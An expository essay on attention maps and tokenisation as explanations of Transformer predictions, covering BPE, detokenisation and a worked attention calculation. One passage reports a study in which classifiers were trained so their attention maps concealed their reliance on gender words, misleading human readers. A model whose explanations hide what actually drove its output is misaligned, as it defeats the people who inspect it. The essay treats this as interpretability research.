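# Tokens and attention as explanations of why language models use their context

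## What an explanation of a model's use of context must answer

A language model is a computer program that takes a text and computes the probability that each token in a fixed vocabulary comes next. A token is a unit of text, often a word or part of a word. Most large language models are Transformers, a design introduced by *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017). A Transformer carries information from earlier tokens to later ones through a mechanism called attention, which assigns a number to each pair of tokens it connects. Anyone with access to the model can display those numbers as a coloured map over the text. Researchers have argued for years over when such a map justifies saying that the model produced one word because it attended to another, and what else one has to measure before saying so.

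### The parts of a Transformer

A model writes text by predicting one token at a time. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, express the probability of a whole text as a product of such predictions. For a text of three tokens, $a$, $b$ and $c$, the product is

$$P(a, b, c) = P(a) \times P(b \mid a) \times P(c \mid a, b)$$

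Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. To generate a sentence, the software picks a token from the current distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The example comes from *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, by Anthropic researchers Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025). If every word and punctuation mark counts as one token, the text has 14 positions. "Sally" is at position 6, and the model makes its prediction at position 14, the second "Aunt".

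At every position the model holds a vector, a list of numbers. The original Transformer used 512 numbers per position, and large models can use tens of thousands. The basic way to compare two vectors is the dot product, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The dot product of (2, 1) and (3, −1) is 6 − 1 = 5. It is positive when the vectors point in broadly the same direction, zero when they are at right angles, and negative when they point in broadly opposite directions.

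The starting vector at each position comes from a lookup table with one row per vocabulary item. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each with two parts, an attention part and an MLP (a multi-layer perceptron, also known as a feedforward network). Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back in:

$$x^{\text{mid}} = x + \text{Attention}, \qquad x^{\text{new}} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x^{\text{mid}})$$

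This running total is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own and keeps whatever one layer adds available to all later layers, unless one of them cancels it.

In each layer, the MLP at position 14 receives only the vector at that position, while several attention heads, running in parallel, receive the vectors from that position and all earlier ones. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes the same structure in current models. At position 14, a head uses dot products to compute an attention weight for each of positions 1 to 14, and these weights sum to one. It then multiplies a transformed copy of each position's vector by that position's weight and adds the sum of the results to the residual stream at position 14. Saying that a head "attends"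 to a position means only that the position receives a large weight.

Without attention heads, information about "Sally" at position 6 could not reach position 14. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has no layers, which can learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack" but cannot use any word before the current one. Adding MLPs would not help, since they also work within one position. At the second "Aunt", such a model could predict names that commonly follow "Aunt" in its training text, but it could not use the earlier "Sally". So attention must have played some part in predicting "Sally". It is much less clear what one can conclude from the weights of a particular head.

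After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the final vector with one stored vector for each vocabulary item. The result is that item's logit, its raw score as a candidate next token. A function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the sum. Since the final vector is a running total, the logits break up into a total as well. With the model's normalisation steps treated as fixed scalings, and $W_U$ standing for the table of stored vectors,

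$$\text{logits} = \Big(x_{\text{start}} + \sum \text{head outputs} + \sum \text{MLP outputs}\Big)\, W_U$$

where every term refers to the last position. One can therefore ask how much a given head added directly to the logit for "Sally". A head may also act indirectly, by changing what later layers compute.

### Three questions about one prediction

Suppose somebody inspects the model at the second "Aunt", finds a head with most of its weight on "Sally", and reports that the model said "Sally" because it attended to "Sally". That report runs together three questions:

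- Where did the head attend?
- What did that do to the prediction?
- Why did it attend there and not elsewhere?

The attention weights show where a head attended, but they need careful reading because a model has many heads that attend to different places. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) reports that the smallest GPT-2 model has 12 layers of 12 heads and the three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 has 28 layers of 24, which makes 144 and 672 attention patterns for a single text. With that many patterns, a search for one that gives the expected word a high weight will often succeed. A head also attends to a position, and the vector there may already hold more than the word at that position. Position 6 can contain the information that "Aunt" came just before it, because heads in earlier layers may have put it there, but it cannot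 contain anything about feeling sad, which comes later in the text.

Attention weights alone do not determine how attention affected the prediction. Imagine three heads with identical attention maps, each giving "Sally" a weight of 0.8 from position 14. The first writes a vector that raises the logit for "Sally". The second writes only that the person is a woman, which helps a later layer choose a pronoun. The third writes almost nothing, because its transformation shrinks the vector at position 6 to near zero. Elhage and colleagues often saw heads like the second in somewhat larger models, where they copied a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words.

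Attention weights also don't show which rule produced them. A head might attend to "Sally" because it favours the most recent name, or because it favours whatever followed "Aunt" last time. Both rules select "Sally" in this text. But if the first sentence were "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally and Uncle Bob", the first rule would select "Bob" and the second would select "Sally". Predicting what the model will do with a new text requires knowing the rule.

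An earlier method developed by Kamath and colleagues traced influence through the model while holding the attention patterns fixed. For the Aunt Sally text, it showed a strong link from the first "Sally" to the logit for "Sally" at the end. Unlike an attention map, this covers the effect on the prediction, but they still judged it "not a useful explanation" because it left out why the model attended to that token and not another. Part of the reason is that an earlier head marks "Sally" as the name of an aunt. The omission is clearer with a multiple-choice prompt. Asked in what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "B", and the earlier method traced this to the "B" in the list. The same could be true of a model that always picks the middle option, because the trace leaves out whatever connects the answer to 1945.

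Researchers can study the effect of attention separately from its cause, as Elhage and colleagues explain with a thought experiment. A researcher runs the model once and records every attention pattern, then runs it again with the recorded patterns put in by hand. The second run doesn't depend on how the patterns arose in the first, so the researcher can work out what each token does to the logits, given the patterns. For the small models Elhage and colleagues studied, which have attention but no MLPs, the logits become a linear function of the tokens. Within each attention head, the QK circuit determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit determines what it writes once it attends there.

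Attention maps can still be informative. Elhage and colleagues point out that when heads act in isolation their patterns are straightforward to interpret, and that for a fair number of tokens "this head attended to an earlier token and predicted that it would recur" describes what their small models did. The patterns are harder to interpret when one head depends on the output of another, as in the Aunt Sally case. The reason for a head's attention may also change with the wording of the prompt. In *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco and colleagues (2026) traced how three models complete sentences that call for the name of a person receiving something, and found that the circuit for this task changed systematically with the structure of the prompt.

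### How attention maps came to pass for explanations

The habit of treating tokens and attention as explanations comes from machine translation, where there were good reasons for it. Older translation systems built each phrase of the output from one phrase of the source, so every translation came with a word alignment, a record of which source words gave rise to which output words. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) notes that one can see such an alignment as an explanation of the translation. The first neural systems provided no alignment, because they compressed the whole source sentence into one fixed-length vector and generated the translation from that.

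*Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) proposed attention as a way around the bottleneck. The system kept a vector for every source word and took a weighted sum of these vectors to produce each output word. The paper suggested treating each weight as the probability that the output word is a translation of that source word. It also plotted the weights as greyscale grids of English words against French words, and used them to identify which source positions the system "considered more important". The grids looked right. When the system translated "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", the bright cells matched "zone" with "Area" and then moved back through the English phrase one word at a time. For the "l'" of "l'homme", the system drew on both "the" and "man", which makes sense because the form of a French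 article depends on the word after it.

*Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017) checked attention against alignments from a separate program by counting how often the source word with the highest attention was the one the program had aligned to the output word. The two matched between 72.5% and 78.0% of the time for five of six language pairs, but only 14.9% of the time for German to English. There, attention appeared to be off by one position, even though the translations were good. Koehn and Knowles knew of no intuitive explanation, but they observed that each source vector in these systems reflects the entire sentence, so the vector next to a word can carry information about that word.

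The Transformer, which arrived in the same year, applied attention within a single text. Vaswani and colleagues suggested that, as a side benefit, this "could yield more interpretable models". Their appendix shows heads that link "making" to "more difficult" several words later, and others that seem to identify what "its" refers to. But these maps were much harder to check than the earlier translation maps. A translator can say which English word "zone" corresponds to, but there is no comparable reference for which earlier words ought to matter when a model predicts "Sally". Each sentence also now produced dozens of maps, and later hundreds, instead of one.

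People kept reading attention maps as before. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) attribute some of the maps' appeal to their resemblance to human reading patterns. They also remark that researchers seldom stated the underlying assumption that a strongly attended token must matter to the decision. Papers challenged that assumption in 2019, and the dispute they began is still open.

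### Faithful and plausible explanations

The most useful distinction in that dispute is between plausible and faithful explanations, which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insisted on in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. It can have either property without the other.

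Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that shows a heatmap, a colouring of the input text by supposed importance, next to each of a model's answers. The system highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking maps and make better decisions, even though none of the maps accurately shows what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that neither human approval nor better human performance is evidence that an explanation is faithful. Their worst case of an unfaithful explanation is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but wrong account of what led to it.

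Attention maps are especially prone to being plausible without being faithful, because readers fill in what the map lacks. A reader who sees "Sally" highlighted knows why a person would look back at that word, and assumes the model attends to it for the same reason and uses it in the same way.

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, produced real attention maps that misled in this way. They trained classifiers to distinguish surgeons from other physicians by their biographies, on data in which gender was a useful clue. One classifier, a recurrent network, placed about half its attention on gender words. Its accuracy was 96.4% with those words in the text and 93.3% without them. When the researchers added a penalty during training for attention to gender words, the share of attention on them fell to 0.08%, but accuracy stayed at 96.4%.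 The network was evidently still using gender, but human participants who saw the manipulated explanations believed that it was not. The experiment shows that a model can rely on words that receive almost no weight in its attention map. It does not measure how often normal attention maps mislead, because ordinary training includes no such penalty.

Jacovi and Goldberg treat a heatmap as a claim that some parts of the input mattered more than others. Researchers can test whether that claim is faithful to the model by erasing the supposedly important words and seeing whether the output changes. Jacovi and Goldberg note that this use of a heatmap assumes each part of the input contributes independently. The Aunt Sally text fits that assumption badly, since "Sally" matters largely because of the "Aunt" in front of it. They don't expect any method to be perfectly faithful, because every explanation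 simplifies, so they ask for degrees of faithfulness rather than a yes-or-no verdict. They also called for an agreed measure, but there still isn't one. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers still rely on stand-in tests that rest on different assumptions, and the conclusions can vary from one task or model to the next.

### The order of the work

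Explaining the prediction of "Sally" properly takes several steps, most of which depend on earlier ones. The first is to find the tokens, because positions exist only once a tokeniser has split the text. The next is to compute the attention weights, which show where each head attended. To learn what that attention did, one has to separate the weight on a position from what the position added to the head's output, and check whether the weights track the prediction at all. Methods that score each input token go beyond any single head, and interventions, which block or alter attention and rerun the model, test whether the supposed cause is real. After these steps, it becomes worth breaking down a head's attention to "Sally" into the properties of the two positions that produced it. Even a good breakdown covers only one head on one text, so learning what the head does in general requires examining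 it on many others.

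## Splitting the text into tokens

The Aunt Sally text has 14 positions only if every word and punctuation mark is one token. This depends on the tokeniser, a separate program that splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary before the model runs. If the vocabulary contains "Aunt" but not "Sally", the tokeniser might split the name into "S" and "ally". The final "Aunt" then moves from position 14 to position 15, and the model has to produce "Sally" in two steps. A researcher studying whether the model attended to "Sally" then has two columns of the attention map to examine and two predictions to explain.

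Using pieces of words is a compromise between using whole words and using single characters. A vocabulary of whole words would have no entry for a new name or a misspelling. Single characters would cover almost any text, but they would make each sentence a much longer sequence, which takes more computation to process. Most language models therefore use vocabularies of tens or hundreds of thousands of items, with common words kept whole and rarer ones split into pieces.

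### Byte-pair encoding

The most widely used way to build such a vocabulary is byte-pair encoding (BPE), which began as a method of data compression. It has a training phase, which produces an ordered list of merges from a sample of text, and an encoding phase, which applies that list to new text. Training the tokeniser comes before training the language model and doesn't involve it. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, set out the training loop:

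1. Put every single character in the sample into the vocabulary, and write each word as a sequence of characters.
2. Count how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs.
3. Join the most frequent pair into a new token wherever it occurs, and add that token to the vocabulary.
4. Go back to step 2, and stop when the vocabulary reaches its planned size.

Suppose the sample contains "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. The starting vocabulary is the ten letters that occur in it. The pair e + s occurs six times in "newest" and three times in "widest", which makes nine. The pair s + t also occurs nine times, and w + e comes next with eight. If the software breaks the tie in favour of e + s, the first four merges are these:

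| Merge | Pair | Count | The four words afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + s | 9 (tied with s + t) | l o w / l o w e r / n e w es t / w i d es t |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | l o w / l o w e r / n e w est / w i d est |
| 3 | l + o | 7 (tied with o + w) | lo w / lo w e r / n e w est / w i d est |
| 4 | lo + w | 7 | low / low e r / n e w est / w i d est |

The pairs must be recounted after every merge. The pair w + e started with eight occurrences, but six of them were in "newest", where the first merge joined that "e" to the "s" after it. Only the two in "lower" remain, too few for w + e to be merged next. After four merges, the vocabulary has 14 items and the sample is 47 tokens long instead of 79.

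To encode a new word, the tokeniser splits it into characters and applies the merges in the order in which it learned them. The word "lowest" does not occur in the sample. It starts as l o w e s t, and the four merges turn it into l o w es t, then l o w est, then lo w est, and then low est. The result matches the word's root and superlative ending, although the algorithm only counted pairs of letters. The same merges leave "newer" as five separate letters, even though "newest" is the most common word in the sample.

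Arbitrary choices in training, such as how to break a tie, affect the vocabulary. If the software had broken the first tie in favour of s + t, "lowest" would still become low + est, but "lost" would become lo + st instead of lo + s + t. Later letters can also change how earlier ones are split. The fragment "lowe" becomes low + e, while "lowest" becomes low + est, so when a text is cut off mid-word, its tokens are not always the first tokens of the complete text.

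### Choices around the merges

Before any merging, most tokenisers cut the text into chunks, usually at spaces, and never merge across the cuts. This stops even a very common phrase such as "New York" from becoming one token (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, *TokSuite*, 2026). The rules for cutting differ from model to model. GPT-2's tokeniser always separates "we'll" into "we" and "'ll", but the tokeniser for BLOOM, a multilingual model, can keep it whole. GPT-4's tokeniser splits long numbers into groups of up to three digits, so "1337" becomes "133" and "7", while others give every digit its own token.

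The toy vocabulary above cannot encode "lowly", because the sample contained no "y". Real tokenisers can have such gaps too. Google's T5 has no token for curly braces, which makes it a poor choice for many programming languages. A common remedy is to start from bytes instead of letters. Computers store all text as bytes, and there are only 256 possible bytes, so a vocabulary that includes them all can represent any text. In the usual encoding, an unaccented English letter is one byte, "é" is two and most Chinese characters are three. A token can therefore be a fragment of a character, which an attention map can't display as readable text. Some models, such as ByT5, skip merges and work directly on bytes. ByT5's vocabulary has 259 items.

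Tokenisers also add special tokens that stand for no text but mark, for example, where a document begins or where the speaker changes. They occupy positions like any other token, and heads can attend to them. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) studied BERT, an early Transformer in which positions can attend forwards as well as backwards. They found that over half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 went to a marker that separates passages.

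BPE has two main rivals. WordPiece also builds its vocabulary by merging, but it scores a pair by how often its two parts occur together relative to how often each occurs at all:

$$\text{score}(a, b) = \frac{\text{count}(ab)}{\text{count}(a) \times \text{count}(b)}$$

On the same four words, its first merge would be i + d. Both letters occur three times, always together, so the pair scores 3/(3 × 3), or 1/3. The pair e + s scores 9/(17 × 9), or 1/17, because "e" occurs 17 times, often without an "s" after it. Unigram instead starts with a large set of candidate pieces, each with a probability, and repeatedly discards those whose removal least lowers the overall probability of the sample. To encode a word, it picks the split whose pieces have the highest combined probability.

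### The same text in different tokens

The number of tokens in a text depends on the tokeniser, which a developer can change from one model to the next. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Opus 4.7. It said the updated tokeniser improved how the model processes text, but turned the same input into roughly 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens, depending on the type of content. Willison (2026) checked this with Anthropic's own counting service in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*. The system prompt for Opus 4.7, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, came to 7,335 tokens, compared with 5,039 for the previous model. That is 1.46 times as many, which is above Anthropic's range. A 30-page PDF consisting mostly of text came to only 1.08 times as many. Because the price per token stayed the same, Willison expected the change to make the model around 40% more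 expensive to use.

The text used to train a tokeniser also affects how many tokens it produces. In *TREX*, Won, Yoo and colleagues (2026) trained tokenisers on different mixtures of 19 languages and compared their token counts with those of GPT-4o's tokeniser. For the same Hungarian text, the count ranged from 0.67 to 1.20 times GPT-4o's, depending on the mixture. An attention map of that text could therefore have almost twice as many rows with one tokeniser as with another.

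Even within one tokeniser, a tiny change to a word can alter how it is split. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) gives examples from Llama 2, an open model from Meta. Llama 2's tokeniser splits "Hawaii" into "Hawai" and "i", but "hawaii" into "ha", "w", "ai" and "i". It splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which means anything like "north" or "east". If an attention map highlights "he" in that word, the highlighted token is a fragment of "northeastern" and is unrelated to the pronoun.

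### What the split does to a model's behaviour

Experiments show that these differences in how a text is split affect how models treat the text, as well as how the map is labelled. The size of the effect depends heavily on the language, the model and the particular split.

Lesci and colleagues asked how much a string's probability changes when it has its own vocabulary entry. Simply comparing strings that have an entry with strings that don't would be misleading, because tokenisers give entries to frequent strings, which models predict better anyway. BPE adds items in order and stops at an arbitrary cutoff, so the researchers compared items close to the cutoff on either side. With a vocabulary of 32,000 merges, the last item included and the first left out are much alike, so a sudden jump in probability at the cutoff must come from the tokeniser. They trained their own models because developers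 rarely publish which items would have come next.

In a small model with 57 million parameters, the average log-probability was −7.72 for strings just inside the cutoff and −10.60 for strings just outside, a difference of 2.88, or a factor of about 17 in probability. In a model with 850 million parameters, the factor was about 2.7. Both factors are averages for fairly rare strings near the cutoff, so they don't show how much having its own token would raise the probability of a common name like "Sally". Lesci and colleagues prove that the effect would be zero in a model that had learned the language perfectly. In practice, the effect dropped early in training and then grew.

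Altıntaş and colleagues compared whole tokenisers by training 14 models of about a billion parameters, each with a different existing tokeniser but the same architecture, sources of text and number of training steps. Tokens that several vocabularies shared started with the same vectors. The researchers then asked the models easy questions in five languages and repeated the questions with realistic disturbances such as typos, missing accents and unusual formatting. The models lost an average of 24% of their original accuracy across all disturbances. The model with TokenMonster lost the least, 17%, although that tokeniser has only 32,000 items and was trained only on English text. The researchers suspect that it did well because TokenMonster splits a given word in fewer different ways, but the model was also less accurate on the undisturbed questions.

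The other 13 models all lost between 22% and 27%, so the choice among the more common tokenisers made a modest difference overall. Making the model larger didn't help much either, as models of 300 million, one billion and seven billion parameters with the same tokeniser lost 26%, 26% and 22%. The experiment cannot show which property of a tokeniser is responsible, because off-the-shelf tokenisers differ in many ways. It also can't completely separate the effect of the split from the effect of the text, since a typo changes the letters as well as the tokens.

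Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, changed only how the text was split, keeping the model and the letters the same. A tokeniser always produces one standard split, but the vocabulary usually allows many others. The word "time" has three gaps between its letters, and each gap can be cut or left uncut, which gives up to eight splits. Ghosh and Jyothi drew splits at random from all the possible ones, applied them to entire prompts in 27 languages, and measured performance on six sets of questions. They also tried splitting every word into single characters.

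| Model | Average relative drop, random splits | Average relative drop, single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.7% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.9% | 20.9% |

Performance fell more in languages whose words the standard tokeniser already broke into many pieces. Further training on varied splits reduced the drop, and training on English alone also reduced it in other languages. This suggests that much of the sensitivity arises because models are trained on only one split of each text.

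English is the main exception. Ghosh and Jyothi cite Zheng and colleagues (2025), who found that models trained to follow instructions performed well across a range of tasks even when English prompts were split in odd ways. Ghosh and Jyothi also found that performance drops less in English than in most languages as the pieces get smaller. In a smaller test in *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024), Llama 2 named a country's capital correctly 95% of the time when the country's name was one token, and 88% of the time when the researchers split the name in two.

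Sometimes a finer split even helps. In *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models*, Liao and Shi (2026) put slashes between the letters of words, which forced the tokeniser to treat each letter separately. They trained simple classifiers to tell from a model's internal vectors whether two words rhyme. With the slashes, accuracy on vectors from a middle layer of GPT-2 rose from 66.2% to 79.1%. But this measures how well a classifier can detect rhymes from the vectors, not whether the model would write better rhymes, and the slashes also add text to the input.

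Averages for English also hide large differences between splits of the same word. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) split "advanced" in two ways and gave the pieces to Llama 2. After "ad" + "vanced", the model predicted continuations such as "technology", much as it did after the unsplit word. After "advance" + "d", it predicted "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" had begun a new word, "draft" or "diet". Only the second split follows English grammar, so a person looking at the pieces would probably have expected it to work better.

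Apart from Lesci and colleagues' study, which measured probabilities rather than success at tasks, these experiments used unusual splits or altered text. The evidence that the standard split of ordinary text leads to wrong answers is weaker. In *Broken Words, Broken Performance*, Pawar, Apte and colleagues (2025) gave four models seven kinds of task and scored each input by how badly the tokeniser had broken up its words. With their best scoring method, the inputs that a model got wrong had significantly worse scores in 17 of 28 combinations of model and task. Rare words are more likely to be split and are also harder in themselves, so this correlation doesn't show how much the splitting contributed to the errors. Pawar and colleagues describe tokenisation as a weak cause of errors.

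Tokens also determine what the model has to produce at each step. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, trained small models to add three-digit numbers, such as 347 + 231 = 578. If each number is one token, the model must choose the whole answer from a thousand possibilities in one step, whereas if each digit is a token, it makes three choices from ten. The researchers tested all four combinations of whole-number and digit tokens in the question and the answer. Only the models that answered in digits learned quickly and reliably, and they did so however the question was split.

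The accuracy of the best trained models doesn't by itself show that the answer's tokens matter more than the question's. Accuracy was 100% with digits throughout and 85.3% with whole numbers throughout, but about 99% in both mixed arrangements. The models' internal vectors provide better evidence. Baeumel and colleagues wrote all numbers backwards, units first, and tested which digits of the answer a simple classifier could recover from the vector at the equals sign. It could recover only the units digit, which came first, in models that answered in digits, but all three digits by the last layer in models that answered in whole numbers.

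How a model splits numbers affects what an attention map can show. If the model writes 578 as one token, attention up to and including the equals sign has to gather everything needed for the answer. If it writes one digit at a time, the equals sign position only has to supply the first digit, and the attention maps for later digits are found at later positions. Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 papers on numerical reasoning and found that only about 10% described how the models split numbers, while 69% compared models that split them differently without mentioning the difference.

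### How early layers reassemble split words

Models can often use a split word because their early layers put it back together, a process that researchers call detokenisation. Most of the evidence concerns the last piece of the word, which is the first position where a model that attends only backwards can hold information about all the pieces. At "S", for example, the model can't yet distinguish "Sally" from "Sam".

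Feucht and colleagues found a trace of this process in 2024. They trained simple classifiers to read from a position's vector which token was there and which tokens came just before it. For most positions in Llama 2 and Llama 3, this worked well in the early layers. At the last piece of a split word, or of a name such as "Star Wars", accuracy dropped sharply within the first few layers. The researchers interpret the drop as a sign that the model replaces the separate pieces with a representation of the whole. But the model may still store information about the pieces in a form that a simple classifier can't read.

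Kaplan and colleagues looked for the whole word directly. They took words that Llama 2 normally handles as one token, split them at random, and compared the vector at the last piece with the stored starting vectors of the whole vocabulary. For 93.2% of the words, the closest match in at least one layer was the original, unsplit word. To test words that never have a token of their own, they copied the vector at the last piece into a new prompt with an instruction to repeat a word. The model reproduced the full word in 64% of cases when the vector came from layers 5 to 7. For 22.6% of the words, no layer's vector produced the full word.

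Kaplan and colleagues also measured attention in more than 5,500 two-piece words. In the first two or three layers, the second piece attended strongly to the first, more strongly than an unsplit word attends to the word before it. In later layers, this attention fell by up to 90%. The MLPs then appeared to supply the word. When the researchers removed the MLP outputs that resembled the whole word, which occurred in only about 5% of layers, the share of words they could recover fell from 85% to 18%. Removing the same number of MLP outputs at random made little difference.

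*Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) reached a compatible result for GPT-2 without running the model on any text. The weights of its first attention layer favour nearby tokens and tokens that are related to each other, which is what joining pieces requires.

Busigin and Pinter give the most detailed account so far. They compared pairs of split words in Llama 2 that shared one piece. For example, "poor" ("po" + "or") and "error" ("err" + "or") share their last piece, but the model reassembled "poor" well and "error" badly. They ran the model on "err" + "or" and replaced the output of one attention layer at the second piece with the output from the run on "po" + "or". Doing this in the second layer moved the final vector on average 53% of the way towards the word from the other run. For pairs that share their first piece, such as "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od",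 replacing the attention output had almost no effect, but replacing the output of the same layer's MLP moved the vector 53% of the way. So attention brings information about the earlier piece to the last one, and the MLP combines it with the piece already there.

Nearly all of the attention heads' effect came from the transformed copy of the first piece's vector that they passed on. Swapping the attention weights between the runs made a negligible difference. Two runs can therefore have practically the same attention map, with a strong link from the second piece to the first, while the model assembles the word in one run and fails in the other.

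Busigin and Pinter found the same division of labour in twelve models from eight families. The process took between one and ten layers, depending mainly on how the model represents the order of tokens. Longer words take more layers. The middle pieces of a word pass information along, so the last piece of a four-piece word can receive information from the first without attending to it directly.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how the MLP helps reassemble split words. Kaplan and colleagues describe the model as retrieving words from an internal lexicon, though a loose one that combines several stored vectors. Busigin and Pinter gradually increased the strength of the MLP's output from zero and found that the quality of the reassembled word rose smoothly to its normal level, without a threshold. They take this as evidence that the model doesn't look up a stored entry. Their method compares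 each split word with an unsplit version, so it covers only words that have a token of their own. It is still unknown whether rare names and technical terms, which are always split, go through the same process.

After the first few layers, a head that attends to "ally" may be collecting information about the whole name "Sally". A large weight on "ally" therefore does not mean that those four letters mattered, and the "S" may have contributed through the earlier layers even if its weight is small. In the early layers, a strong link between two pieces may only reflect their being joined into a word. Other heads link the parts of a split item, such as the two pieces of a year, for more specific purposes.

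### Checks before reading an attention map

The first step is to print the tokens with visible boundaries, using the tokeniser for the exact model version. Heatmaps drawn over normal text tend to hide the splits, so readers may be unable to tell whether a shaded word is one position or five. If the explanation compares two prompts, both need to be printed. Changing "Hawaii" to "hawaii" in Llama 2 adds two positions and moves everything after it, so cells with the same coordinates in the two maps no longer refer to the same words.

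Many tokenisers attach a space to the word that follows it, so "Sally" with a space in front and "Sally" without one are different tokens with different starting vectors. A word's token can change when the word moves to the beginning of the text or into quotation marks. A stray space at the end of a prompt often causes trouble because it may become a token of its own. The model then has to continue with a word that lacks its usual leading space, which seldom happens in its training text.

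Special tokens belong in the printout too, including any that the software adds automatically. If an attention map leaves them out, the visible weights no longer sum to one. Some tools rescale the remaining weights to sum to one, which can make a head look strongly focused on a word when most of its attention went to a special token or to the first token.

Finally, anyone who turns a map of tokens into a map of words has to choose a rule for combining the pieces. Clark and colleagues needed one because they wanted to compare BERT's attention with grammatical relations between words, and the tokeniser had split about 8% of the words in their data. They added up the attention that a word's pieces receive and averaged the attention that its pieces give out. Here is how that works for one head and the text "Aunt Sally smiled", with invented weights and "Sally" in two pieces:

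| Attention from | to "Aunt" | to "S" | to "ally" | to "smiled" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Aunt" | 1.0 | | | |
| "S" | 0.7 | 0.3 | | |
| "ally" | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | |
| "smiled" | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The attention from "smiled" to "Sally" is 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6. With 0.2 for "Aunt" and 0.2 for "smiled" itself, the row adds up to one. The attention from "Sally" to "Aunt" is the average of 0.7 and 0.1, which is 0.4, and the attention from "Sally" to itself is the average of 0.3 and 0.9, which is 0.6, so this row also adds up to one. If we averaged the attention that the pieces receive instead of adding it, the attention from "smiled" to "Sally" would be only 0.3, and the row for "smiled" would add up to 0.7.

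The rule keeps the totals right, but it loses information. The link of 0.8 from "ally" to "S", which might be the assembly of the name, now looks like a word attending to itself. The average of 0.4 for "Aunt" matches neither piece's value. In a model that attends only backwards, showing only the last piece's row is often better, because the assembled word is usually represented there. Adding up also gives higher totals to words with many pieces. If a head spreads its attention evenly over ten tokens, a word in four pieces receives 0.4 and an unsplit word 0.1. The caption of a word-level map should therefore give the rule for combining pieces and the number of pieces in each highlighted word.

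## Computing an attention pattern

Once the tokens are fixed, a head's attention weights follow from a short calculation. Vaswani and colleagues wrote it as one formula that covers every position at once:

$$\text{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The head computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector at each position. These are the rows of the tables $Q$, $K$ and $V$, respectively. $QK^T$ contains the dot product of every query with every key, and $d_k$ is the number of entries in a query or a key.

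### One head, step by step

Suppose the text is "Sally smiled again", with one token per word, and consider a single head at the position of "again". Training sets the head's four matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$, which then stay the same for every text.

1. Project. The head multiplies the residual stream vector at each position by $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ to get that position's query, key and value. In the original Transformer, this turned 512 numbers into three vectors of 64.
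2. Match. It takes the dot product of the query at "again" with the key at each position.
3. Scale. It divides each dot product by $\sqrt{d_k}$, which gives the attention scores.
4. Mask. It replaces the score of every later position with minus infinity.
5. Normalise. The softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each by the total, which gives the attention weights.
6. Sum. The head multiplies each position's value by its weight and adds up the results.
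7. Write. It multiplies the sum by $W_O$, which restores the full length, and adds the result to the residual stream at "again".

Here is the calculation with invented numbers. Queries and keys have four entries, so the scaling step divides by 2. The query at "again" is (2, 0, 1, 1).

| Position | Key | Dot product | Score | Exponential | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sally" | (1, 0, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 | (3, 0) |
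| "smiled" | (1, 3, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 | (0, 2) |
| "again" | (0, 1, 1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 | (1, −1) |

The exponentials add up to 11.107, and 7.389/11.107 is 0.665. The weighted sum of the values is about (2.09, 0.40), which the head then multiplies by $W_O$.

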